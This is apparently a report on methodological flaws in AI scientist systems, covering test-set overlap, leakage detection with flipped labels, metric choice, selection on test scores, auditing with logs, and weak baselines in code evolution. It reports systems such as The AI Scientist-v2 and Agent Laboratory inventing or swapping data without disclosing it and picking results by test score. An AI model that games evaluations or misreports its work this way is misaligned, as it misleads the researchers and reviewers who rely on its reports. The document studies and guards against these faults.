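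The easiest fix would be to rescore the saved predictions without the repeated items, but too few items would remain. The calculation above leaves, on average, fewer than one of the 200 items with two operators and about nine with four, rather than the 86 that would be left if 57% were the share of repeated items. The remaining items would at least be representative, because the function draws every expression with equal probability. In a test set that mixed short and long expressions, the long ones would rarely be repeated, so the remainder would be harder than the original set.

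A corrected rerun would list all 162 expressions, set aside perhaps 32 for testing and train both methods on draws from the other 130. Each test expression would account for about 3 percentage points of accuracy, so the rerun would have to repeat the split many times with different expressions held out. The models are tiny and train for only 30 passes through the data, so the repeats would take little compute.

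Such a rerun would test the models on expressions they had not seen, but it would still be a weak test of compositional generalisation. A model that has seen 4+3 may get 3+4 right despite having learned little about what either digit means. It could also get 7*5 right by averaging the answers to 6*5 and 8*5.

A redesigned experiment would control which combinations appear in training. For example, the training set could include 7 in sums but never in products, and the test could ask for 7*5. To answer, a model would have to apply what it had learned about 7 from addition to multiplication. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) notes that researchers mostly judge compositional generalisation by performance on held-out test sets. The choice of what to hold out therefore largely determines what a result means.

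The AI Scientist originally planned to use more suitable datasets, SCAN and COGS, which researchers built to test models on combinations missing from their training data. One SCAN test, for example, trains a model on "jump" alone and on other commands such as "walk twice", then asks for "jump twice". The system later replaced these datasets with random arithmetic. A critic who read only the plan would have seen suitable datasets and no sign of an overlap.

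The redesign would also have to apply the penalty to the LSTM's hidden states, as the paper describes. Yamada and colleagues found that the code instead applies it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it. An embedding is the same wherever its symbol occurs, so penalising the distance between neighbouring symbols pulls the representations of digits and operators towards one another. This could make the digits harder to tell apart. Even if the test set had not overlapped with the training data, the original code would have tested a different idea from the one in the paper. The developers suggested running the hidden-state version as well.

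We found no published rerun of this experiment that removes the duplicates. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025) describes an independent replication of The AI Scientist's process, but the replication generated eight new research projects instead of repeating this one. The developers retrained two of the paper's models to check a different result, a score of 100% for an LSTM with an attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input.

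| Numbers used | LSTM with attention | Baseline LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, as in the paper | 100% | 85% |
| 10 to 19 | 56% | 0% |

They concluded that the original task was too easy, which seems right, but the rerun changed the numbers and left the overlap in place. Two possible operators and the numbers 10 to 19 give 200 possible expressions, so if the training set still had 1,000 draws, about 99% of the test items would again have been in it. The baseline's 0% would then mean that it could not learn the larger answers even from examples it had seen. Neither model in this check used the penalty at different strengths, so the check provides no evidence about the paper's main claim.

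### Design flaws in the two rejected papers

The developers' other two submissions also had design flaws, and in both the comparison did not match the conclusion. One studied how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. It concluded that temperature scaling, a standard way of adjusting a trained model's confidence, helped only a little, but the code defined it and never used it. Saved outputs would have been enough to run the missing comparison, because temperature scaling only adjusts a trained model's outputs.

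The other paper was about recognising crop pests in photographs and drew conclusions about "multi-dataset training". But the system had trained a separate model on each of three datasets, which contained satellite images, medical images and everyday objects. None of them showed pests. The system had also written code to train a single model on all three, but that code failed to run. Yamada and colleagues think the system would probably have used this code if it had worked, and that it settled for a version that ran without errors.

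Reviewers noticed signs of both problems without seeing a rerun. One complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, and another asked what multi-dataset training could mean when the datasets had different numbers of classes. Even so, one reviewer gave the pest paper a 7, which was also the accepted paper's highest score.

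## A controlled test of two AI scientist systems for leakage, metric choice and selective reporting

The system's developers found the overlap in the workshop paper when they went back through its code. One case can't show how often AI scientist systems make a mistake, or what triggers it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests in which particular mistakes would leave a measurable trace, and ran two systems through them many times. One was The AI Scientist-v2, which wrote the workshop paper. The other was Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written report. The tests covered dataset choice, leakage, metric choice, and reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data.

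### Why the task had to be new

Each system had to write a program that classifies strings of symbols as "accept" or "reject". Each symbol is one of four shapes in one of four colours. A hidden rule that combines several conditions determines the correct label. For example, the rule might accept a string only if it contains exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and it has an even number of squares.

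Inventing the task avoided two problems with familiar ones. Language models are trained on much of the web, including public datasets and papers about them, so a high score on a public dataset could come from memory. A system might also choose a dataset because it is famous, which an observer could mistake for a preference for easy ones. The invented task let the researchers set how hard each dataset was, how many labels were wrong and how far two measures disagreed. The drawback is that nobody does research on strings of coloured shapes, and a system may behave differently when its training data includes other researchers' work on the task.

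### Picking four datasets out of twenty

For the first test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each step made one change, which lengthened the strings, added symbols or complicated the rule. They replaced the dataset names with random five-letter codes and shuffled the list on every run. The system had to pick four datasets for its experiment knowing only each one's code and an invented "state of the art" score, which was higher for easier datasets.

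Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82.4% of those runs it took the first four on the list, which a random choice of four would do about once in 4,845 tries. Without the prior scores, it did so in 79.6% of 927 choices. Because the list was in random order, this still gave a fair mix of difficulties. On a real list, the mix would depend on how the list was sorted.

The AI Scientist-v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas with the prior scores and 1,000 without them. Only 350 of the first group and 308 of the second named their datasets. The datasets chosen in those ideas were as follows.

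| Difficulty | With prior scores | Without prior scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The comparison shows that seeing the scores made the system lean towards easy datasets. Its even spread without the scores is no sign of good judgement, since it had only meaningless codes to go by. It is less clear why the scores pushed it towards easy datasets. The instructions asked it to justify its choice by how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting a favourable selection. But if the best earlier score on an easy dataset is 95%, there is little room to beat it, so a system trying to show a large improvement should have preferred the hard ones.

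Luo and colleagues stopped both systems before they ran any experiments, having checked that the systems' dataset choices rarely changed later. The test therefore doesn't show whether other datasets would have led to different conclusions. Finding out would require training a system's method on the 16 datasets it passed over as well as the ones it chose.

### Wrong labels as a leak detector

The leakage test relied on deliberately false answers, an idea that Luo and colleagues adapted from a proposal for catching p-hackers, researchers who try analyses until one looks significant. They took a clean dataset with 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test strings and flipped some labels at random, from "accept" to "reject" or the reverse. If a program applies the true rule correctly to a share *a* of the strings, and a share *n* of the test labels is wrong, its expected score is

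a × (1 − n) + (1 − a) × n

With 30% of labels flipped, a program that has learned the rule perfectly scores 70%, and one that applies it correctly to 90% of strings scores 66%. No method can beat 70% on average without access to the test labels, because nothing in a string shows whether its label was flipped. A program that has learned the rule and memorised 1,000 of the 10,000 test labels scores about 73%, and a 3-point excess would stand out on a test set that large.

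The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of labels, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well, and ran each system five times on each combination. They did not tell the systems about the false labels and presented the ceiling as the score to beat. The detector worked as intended in one Agent Laboratory run, where the system's program, trained on clean labels, scored 99.6% on the training data and 79.8% on the test data, just under the 80% ceiling.

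Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71.00% against 70%, and its code turned out to have used only a subset of the supplied data. The score alone is weak evidence of anything. Luo and colleagues do not give the size of the subset, but suppose it was 1,000 randomly chosen test items. The share of correct labels then varies from one subset to the next, with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

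In some subsets, 71% or 72% of the labels are correct, so the ceiling is higher. A program that knew the rule but had never seen a test label would score 71% or more about one time in four.

The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth, which chance cannot explain. With 20% of labels flipped, a program that could not see the test labels would get a perfect score on even 50 test items only about once in 70,000 tries. In these four runs, and in a fifth that reached 80.30% against a ceiling of 80%, the system had used a subsample of the supplied data or made up its own dataset. A made-up dataset need not contain any flipped labels, so a score of 100% is possible on it. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution.

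In one run, Agent Laboratory also tested on invented data, which according to its logs was to save time, and did not disclose this in the paper. The run scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the detector would have missed the problem, and someone had to check what the system had done to find it.

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk on the same study, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that the systems did peek, but the study's results do not support that. Luo and colleagues' conclusion is safest for the runs that scored close to the ceiling. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, and a program that would score 55% without peeking could memorise a fifth of the test answers and still report only 64%.

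Reading the code is enough to establish that a system swapped the data, but not whether the method works. That would require a corrected rerun, training and testing the same method on the data supplied, which Luo and colleagues do not report.

### Two measures made to disagree

To test for cherry-picking, the researchers needed two measures with an equal claim to be the right one. They invented a pair. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each string a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

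shape-weighted accuracy = total weight of the strings classified correctly / total weight of all strings

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Take two strings, one with four shapes and one colour, the other with one shape and four colours. A program that gets only the first right has a shape-weighted accuracy of 4/5, or 80%, and a colour-weighted accuracy of 1/5, or 20%.

Luo and colleagues then made the two measures diverge by mislabelling 30% of the test strings that had all four shapes, or 30% of those that had all four colours. They confirmed the effect on a simple text classifier, which scored about 95% by both measures on clean labels. With the false labels on four-shape strings, it scored 68.0% shape-weighted and 71.5% colour-weighted. With them on four-colour strings, it scored 66.6% and 61.6%. A system that selected the measure with the higher score would therefore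 report the colour-weighted score in the first condition and the shape-weighted score in the second.

Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended mainly on which one the instructions listed first. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, it used that measure alone in all 20 runs, ten in each condition. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it used both measures in 17 runs and shape-weighted accuracy alone in three. In those three runs, the false labels were on many-coloured strings, which made shape-weighted accuracy the higher of the two.

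In 13 of the 40 runs, the system left out the less flattering measure, so a reader of one of those papers could reasonably have suspected cherry-picking. The crossed design counters that suspicion for the ten runs in which shape-weighted accuracy came first, because the system made the same choice even when that choice made its results look worse. The logs also count against cherry-picking, since they show that Agent Laboratory chose its measure while planning, before it had any results to improve. The other three runs fit cherry-picking but are weak evidence of it. If they had fallen at random among the 20 runs that used the same order, all three would have been in the flattering condition about one time in ten.

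The AI Scientist-v2 used both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and shape-weighted accuracy alone in two. In the other 16 it used neither, but instead used measures such as the F1 score (which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive calls that are right), the training loss or one of its own. This was partly because the instructions asked for "evaluation metrics like" the two, although they also required test results on the metrics provided. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse by either system, only arbitrary choices. Anyone with the saved predictions could rescore them to check whether these choices mattered.

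### Picking the winner by its test score

An AI scientist system usually tries several experiments and carries the most promising one forward. If it chooses by test score, the score it reports is too high. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores vary independently. On 10,000 test items, each score has a standard error of 0.4 points. The highest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true accuracy, so reporting it overstates accuracy by about half a point. On 100 items the overstatement is nearly 5 points, and it grows with the number of methods tried.

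Both systems use a language model as the selector, and its input can include test results. To see whether it relied on them, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects from each system and took five candidate experiments from each project, chosen so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second version of each project with the test scores reversed, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each selector chose ten times from each version of each project, giving 200 choices per system for each version.

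| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

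Only the test scores differed between the versions, so they must have caused the shift. Ten repeats on the same project are less informative than ten different projects, but a move from 0% to 49% is too large for that to matter. When the candidate with the worst validation score had the best test score, The AI Scientist-v2 picked it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's selector was less affected and still chose the candidate with the best validation score more often than any other.

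This is good evidence that the flaw exists, but much weaker evidence of how far the systems' published scores are inflated, because a complete reversal is artificial. Where validation and test scores agree, the selector will usually choose the same candidate with or without the test scores. Because a known rule generates the task's labels, the researchers could easily have measured the inflation by producing 10,000 new strings and scoring the winning programs on them, but they do not report doing so.

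*cua-speedrun* (2026) gives a small example of a test on held-out data. A coding agent searched for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent worked with results from six models and saw only its validation error, which fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 over 34 versions of its method. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One model is a very small test set, but the near-perfect validation figure was clearly a product of the search.

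Developers can prevent selection on test results by keeping those results from the selector. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research agent that uses one set of data to guide its search and another to pick the final answer, with test scores withheld from both processes. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) reports a similar precaution in one of its own evaluations, on a set of public data-science competitions. Its developers replaced the language-model selector with scores on a fifth of the training data and used the real test set once, at the end.

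### How much an auditor gains from logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could spot these faults afterwards. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, give a yes-or-no judgement on whether the fault was present. The model received either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
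|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was nearly useless for detecting these flaws. For leakage, the test's design may have guaranteed that result. Leakage was rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers planted it by editing the code to put test data in the training set and changing the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If a paper stayed the same, no reader could have detected the leak from it, whereas a real leak might have produced a suspiciously high score, as it did in the civil war studies.

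The logs and code clearly helped, but the auditor received them together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. The published prompt for detecting selection on test results also oddly ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor saw that wording, it may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test, where half the projects had the fault. If only one in ten submissions had it, an auditor that finds 78% of faults and wrongly flags 30% of sound work would be right in fewer than a quarter of its accusations. The auditor's instructions can also change these rates a lot. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a different AI auditor check scientific code, and it flagged 68.7% of the correct programs. When told to judge the single step each program was meant to carry out rather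 than the whole problem, it flagged 36.0% of them, but it also caught fewer of the defective programs (72.8%, down from 87.7%).

### What a log can prove

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. These records can prove what a system chose and when. For example, the log of Agent Laboratory's planning stage is enough to rule out, without an experiment, that the system chose a measure to suit its results, because there were no results yet.

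For selection on test results, a log with every candidate's validation and test scores can partly answer the second question, whether the flaw changes the conclusion. A reviewer can find the candidate with the best validation score and see what test score the system should have reported. If the paper reports 84.0% and that candidate scored 83.8% on the test set, the final selection added 0.2 points. But Agent Laboratory builds its next experiments on the candidate it selects, so each choice also affects which candidates exist later, and no log contains the experiments the system would have run if it had chosen differently.

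When a system invents data or makes a biased choice of datasets, the log doesn't show how this affected the result. Finding out would require a score on the proper data, which nobody has computed.

A log may also agree with a false paper. Dong tested a program that checks whether each number in a report matches the file it came from. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound explanation of the fault in 21 cases, so a critic that reads the material can sometimes catch consistent errors. Omissions may be harder to catch. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers altered reports and asked AI auditors to find the changes using the project's records. All three auditors missed the deletion of a warning that the validation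 data had been used both to select the model and for its final evaluation.

### Later tests with newer models

Luo and colleagues tested two systems on one invented task, using models from 2025. They had to replace the model that writes code for The AI Scientist-v2 because the default was no longer available. They warn against extrapolating to other systems and fields.

The closest study to a replication is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which reused the choice among 20 coded datasets and the symbol task with a 70% ceiling. It tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on three scenarios for each kind of fault, for a total of 21 runs per fault, and judged the results against checklists. It recorded no failures for peeking at test data or cherry-picking measures, and one for choosing datasets badly.

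This is encouraging, but 21 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 13%. One run per model on each scenario was also too few to reveal a statistical bias like the one towards easy datasets, which took hundreds of research ideas to measure. The study did not repeat the test with reversed scores because the models worked in a simple loop with no separate selector. A better model would not necessarily fix the flaw that test detects, because the surrounding software determines whether the selector receives test results.

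Models still often invented data in tests by Yang and colleagues. When given files that were empty or had too little data for the task, they finished with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and did not disclose it in 13 of those. When the instructions no longer forbade them to stop or report failure, they still used synthetic data in 35 runs, but left it undisclosed in only two. The pressure to finish seems to have affected disclosure more than the use of synthetic data.

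Other recent evidence on selective reporting is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a reading of the raw model calls and all the committed code from two AI-run projects found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), by contrast, agents given different prior beliefs searched different sets of possible analyses, and many of their final reports passed a methodological review.

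*Inference after coding agents* (2026) tackles this by rerunning the agent many times and comparing its analyses. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of these analyses sound. Yet the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, mostly because the agents had tried alternatives such as different ways of measuring employment. Each report could pass review by itself, and the bunching was visible only across many runs.

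## Weak baselines: AI-run searches compared with simpler methods

Trying many alternatives also distorts a comparison when only one side gets the extra attempts. In the example of the urgent messages, the agent tried forty combinations of settings for its new method and one for the old. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of forty random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the tuned method would lead by about 3 points, which is the whole difference between 84% and 81%. The real effect would tend to be smaller, because default settings are usually better than a random combination. The new method may really be right 84% of the time, but its lead reflects how little the old method was tuned.

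A baseline can also be weak because it had less compute or because someone reimplemented it badly. Sometimes the obvious simple method is missing. A reader can spot that in the results table, but someone has to run the method to find out what it would have scored.

### How a language model evolves programs

Code evolution uses a language model to search for good programs. One standard problem is to fit 26 circles inside a square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program outputs the centres and radii, and a checker confirms that the circles fit and adds up the radii. The system selects some earlier programs for a mix of high scores and variety, puts them in the model's prompt, and asks for an improved version. It runs and scores the new program, then repeats the process hundreds of times.

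Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds this way. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar system that is open source and has tens of settings. In both, the language model proposes only the candidate programs. People choose the problem, write the checker and decide what to compare the system with, so they are responsible for any missing baseline.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran two baselines that the field had often left out. In random sampling, the model receives the same prompt repeatedly, and the best program is kept. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs (20 in the mathematical problems), and three chosen at random from those that ran successfully are included, with their scores, in the prompt for the next batch. The process restarts after ten batches. Neither baseline favours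 high-scoring programs when the prompt is built.

| Domain | Limit per method | Evolution system | Random sampling against it | Sequential sampling against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 2 better, 2 equal, 5 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 3 worse |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 4 worse |
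| Ten hard optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | better on 8 | better on 8 |
| Designing agents for mathematics questions | roughly 50 to 90 designs tested | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | no clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | not run |

Gideoni and colleagues summarise the mathematical results by counting how often each baseline matched or exceeded ShinkaEvolve, which was 4 times out of 9 for random sampling and 6 out of 9 for sequential sampling. These counts include ties, and the results are less favourable to random sampling when the ties are separated, as they are in the table, because it won twice and lost five times. Sequential sampling's six wins in ten competitions are also weak evidence that it is better than AIDE, since an equally good method would win at least six 38% of the time. The eight wins on the optimisation problems are more convincing, since chance would produce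 a result at least that good about 5% of the time.

The results suggest that the simple methods are about as good as the elaborate ones, which is enough to undermine a claim that the elaborate machinery is responsible for finding the good programs. On one mathematical problem, all three methods reached 0.3521 (lower is better), the same as AlphaEvolve and slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, so the improvement came from the researchers' change to the problem and did not depend on which search they used.

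The weakest part of the design is that ShinkaEvolve was run only once per mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. The researchers generated extra programs to estimate how much the baselines' results vary, but they had no such estimate for ShinkaEvolve. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which presents another evolution system, also mentions that this variation makes improvements expensive to verify.

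### A prompt that helps only one side

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, including the best known result and suggestions to pay attention to the corners and use a particular optimisation package. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing reported for it in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one run out of three. Six runs are very few, and if the prompt made no difference, four successes would be split this way between the prompts one time in five. Still, if a paper gave the default prompt to its own system and the minimal one to the baseline, nobody could tell whether the system or the advice was responsible for the result.

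Both methods should get the same prompt, and it should not be tailored to one of them. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the expert prompt to the baselines, their results got worse, with random sampling falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect that the developers wrote the prompt's advice to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. For the main comparison they therefore gave every method the minimal prompt, which nobody had tuned for any of them. That makes the comparison fairer in this respect, though it might still understate what an evolution system can do with good advice.

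### The majority vote that nobody needed to search for

In the last domain, the AI systems designed scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. A scaffold might prompt the model for a solution, then a criticism, then a corrected solution. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then tested them on the 2025 questions.

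An obvious alternative is to ask the model the same question five or ten times and return the most common answer. This majority vote needs no search, and it did better on the 2025 questions than every scaffold the searches had selected in the usual way. The searches' accuracy fell by more than 10% between 2024 and 2025, while the majority vote's fell by only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that affects both methods.

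The searches lost more because they had picked scaffolds with lucky scores from dozens that had each answered only 30 questions three times. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of outscoring random sampling's in a single run. When they then retested promising scaffolds more times before choosing one, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote of ten.

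### How developers of search methods have responded

Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive at its defaults. All this makes it less likely that they simply ran the system badly. They also cite a later paper on searching for mathematical proofs, written by a team that includes at least two of AlphaEvolve's developers. That paper found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

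Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that the two baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. But their own method, which repeatedly asks the model to edit the best program found so far, is just as simple. They compared it with repeatedly editing the original program, using the same number of model responses and three seeds. On the circle problem, only versions that kept the best program reached the top scores. On a second problem, editing the original came fairly close, and on a third the two did not differ significantly. Selecting by score, which is one ingredient of evolution, therefore seems to help on some problems. Beck and colleagues also tried adding rules for keeping variety and combining programs, and found them unnecessary.

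Evolution clearly beat prompting in at least one case. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Every setup used the same model, task prompt, checker and final selection rule, and had ten runs of 64 proposals each. Evolution kept improving as it used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. This comparison is better controlled than most, and it suggests that the value of evolution depends on the problem.

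Which search does best may also depend on the budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolution strategies with up to forty runs each. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computers, EvoX came last when each strategy had one run and first when each kept the best of forty. A tie at $20 therefore doesn't guarantee a tie at $2,000. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, but on one of their problems, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. Mathematicians had already reached 592 before AlphaEvolve found 593, so comparing searches that got no further than 438 gives little evidence about which could reach 594.

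### Having a language model build the missing baseline

Reviewers rarely have time to build a good baseline. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. In each paper, human researchers had presented a deep-learning method, for example to predict how well a compound dissolves, and the AI-built baselines checked their claims.

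The study measures how much of the deep-learning method's advantage over a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average, the new baseline recovers:

share recovered = (baseline score − trivial score) / (deep-learning score − trivial score)

In the solubility task, the trivial predictor has an error of 1.10 and the deep-learning model has an error of 0.95, so a baseline with an error of 0.96 would close about 93% of the gap between them. Across the 36 tasks, the typical baseline closed a median of 95.5% of the gap and a mean of 85.7%. It matched or beat the deep-learning method in 12 tasks and closed less than half the gap in six.

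The median of 95.5% overstates how close the baselines come to deep learning, because a trivial predictor can be extremely bad. For the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error is 11.2 and the deep-learning model's is 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.75 would recover 95.5% of that gap but still have nearly three times the deep-learning model's error. The 12 matches are therefore more informative than the median.

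Each attempt required little computing. The agent wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores without a graphics chip, and made an average of about 15 requests to the model's provider. Ellington and colleagues made five attempts per task, and 23 of the 180 attempts crashed without usable predictions. On a separate set of nine tasks, the mean share recovered rose from 0.88 to 0.96 when five hours of revisions were allowed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Preparing the tasks took additional work. AI agents first found each paper's data and reconstructed its split and measure, and people then checked that the tasks were suitable.

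A baseline that had seen the test answers would be worse than no baseline, so the researchers kept the test labels outside the container in which the agent worked. The agent's only internet access was to its own model. It also couldn't use pretrained weights, because a model trained on public data might already have seen the test items. To prevent overtuning, the researchers had the agent estimate its accuracy on part of the training data and make a single submission, which they scored only afterwards. They also dropped one task from the longer runs because the number of times a row was repeated in its test file revealed the label.

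Claude may still have learned about the papers or their data in training. In at least 23 tasks, the documentation it read also included the score to beat. That score reveals no test labels, but it gave the agent a target that the original researchers' baselines did not have. For 13 tasks, the study compares a result on one split of the data with a single published figure from an evaluation that used several splits. A narrow match could therefore be due to chance in how the data were split, and Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the deep-learning models to check.

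"Simple" is also only a loose description of these baselines. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" baseline, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced scores used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A match therefore shows that someone with half an hour and an ordinary computer could get the published score, not that neural networks were unnecessary. A failure to match shows even less, because the agent might have missed a better baseline.

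### A baseline 95% below the published results

In the studies above, people decided what to compare. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper, with AI agents choosing the hypotheses, datasets, baselines and measures. Three attempts failed. In one case, the system kept testing its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.

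Suppose a standard method usually scores 1,000 points in a game, but the agent's copy of it scores 50. If the new method scores 100, the agent could report that it doubled the baseline's score, even though both scores are far below the standard method's usual result. Anyone who looks up the published score can see that the copy is broken, but finding out whether the new idea improves on a working baseline requires rerunning the experiment with one.

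This check catches only large failures. Trehan and Chopra also found that the coding agent made up its own settings when writing baselines instead of using those in the plan. If such a change lowered a baseline's score by 3 points, the drop could easily look like an ordinary difference between two implementations. Published scores also don't help when the task is new or the agent picks an unsuitable baseline. In another attempt, the agent chose a method built for discrete inputs for a continuous control problem.

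### What a fair comparison has to equalise

Each method should get a comparable amount of tuning. The simplest rule is to give each the same number of trials, including those the researcher discarded. That is harder when one method has tens of settings and another has none, as with ShinkaEvolve and random sampling. When the tuning can't be exactly equal, any remaining advantage should go to the method that the conclusion disfavors. Gideoni and colleagues did this by tuning ShinkaEvolve a little and leaving their own baselines close to sensible defaults, so a tie is more persuasive than if they had tuned the baselines and left ShinkaEvolve near its defaults.

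Compute must also be equal, but the result can depend on how it is measured. For the same $20, the simple baselines took one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Matching the number of programs instead of the cost made the baselines look slightly worse, because ShinkaEvolve's programs were a bit cheaper. The measure should match the claim. If a developer says a system saves money, the comparison should give every method the same budget. It should also report hours and program counts for readers with other constraints.

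Information includes the prompt, any starting program and any knowledge of how the task is organised. One task used by Ellington and colleagues was to predict finger forces from nerve and muscle recordings. The documentation told the agent to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and the baseline matched the published method. In another experiment the agent had the paper but not that instruction, and it recovered only 15% of the gap. A critic who saw only the second result might have concluded that the task needed deep learning.

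The new method and the baseline should also have the same selection rule. If the new method's result is the best of five runs, the baseline's should be too. Researchers should choose both runs on validation data, with the same number of repetitions. In the scaffold experiment, retesting candidates before choosing one made a visible difference even though the search was unchanged.

When everything else is already equal, adding the missing baseline may take only one extra condition. Running random sampling on the nine mathematical problems would cost $20 each, or $180 in total, and the existing ShinkaEvolve runs would not need to be repeated. Removing ten components of ShinkaEvolve one at a time would cost ten times as much. If random sampling does as well as the full system, most of those tests can wait, although a helpful component and a harmful one might be cancelling each other out.

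An extra condition can also test just one part of a system. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents run their own small experiments between official evaluations. The paper compares this system with a matched version without the experiments, so the difference in results measures what the experiments add.

The saving is possible only if the old result can be reused. ShinkaEvolve's published score on the circle problem came from a roughly $12 run with the expert prompt, so it could not be used in a comparison with minimal prompts. Gideoni and colleagues had to rerun ShinkaEvolve as well as run their baselines.

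## Confounded comparisons: experiments by AI agents that lack the right control

If the new method in the urgent-message experiment had 50,000 training messages and the old one had 30,000, the experiment would lack a control even with fair tuning. A control is a condition that matches another in everything except the one thing under study.

### Four conditions instead of two

The table gives invented results for all four combinations of method and training data, though the agent ran only two of them. Each figure is assumed to be an average over enough seeds and test messages to make chance negligible.

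| | 30,000 messages | 50,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 81% (run) | 86% |
| New method | 79% | 84% (run) |

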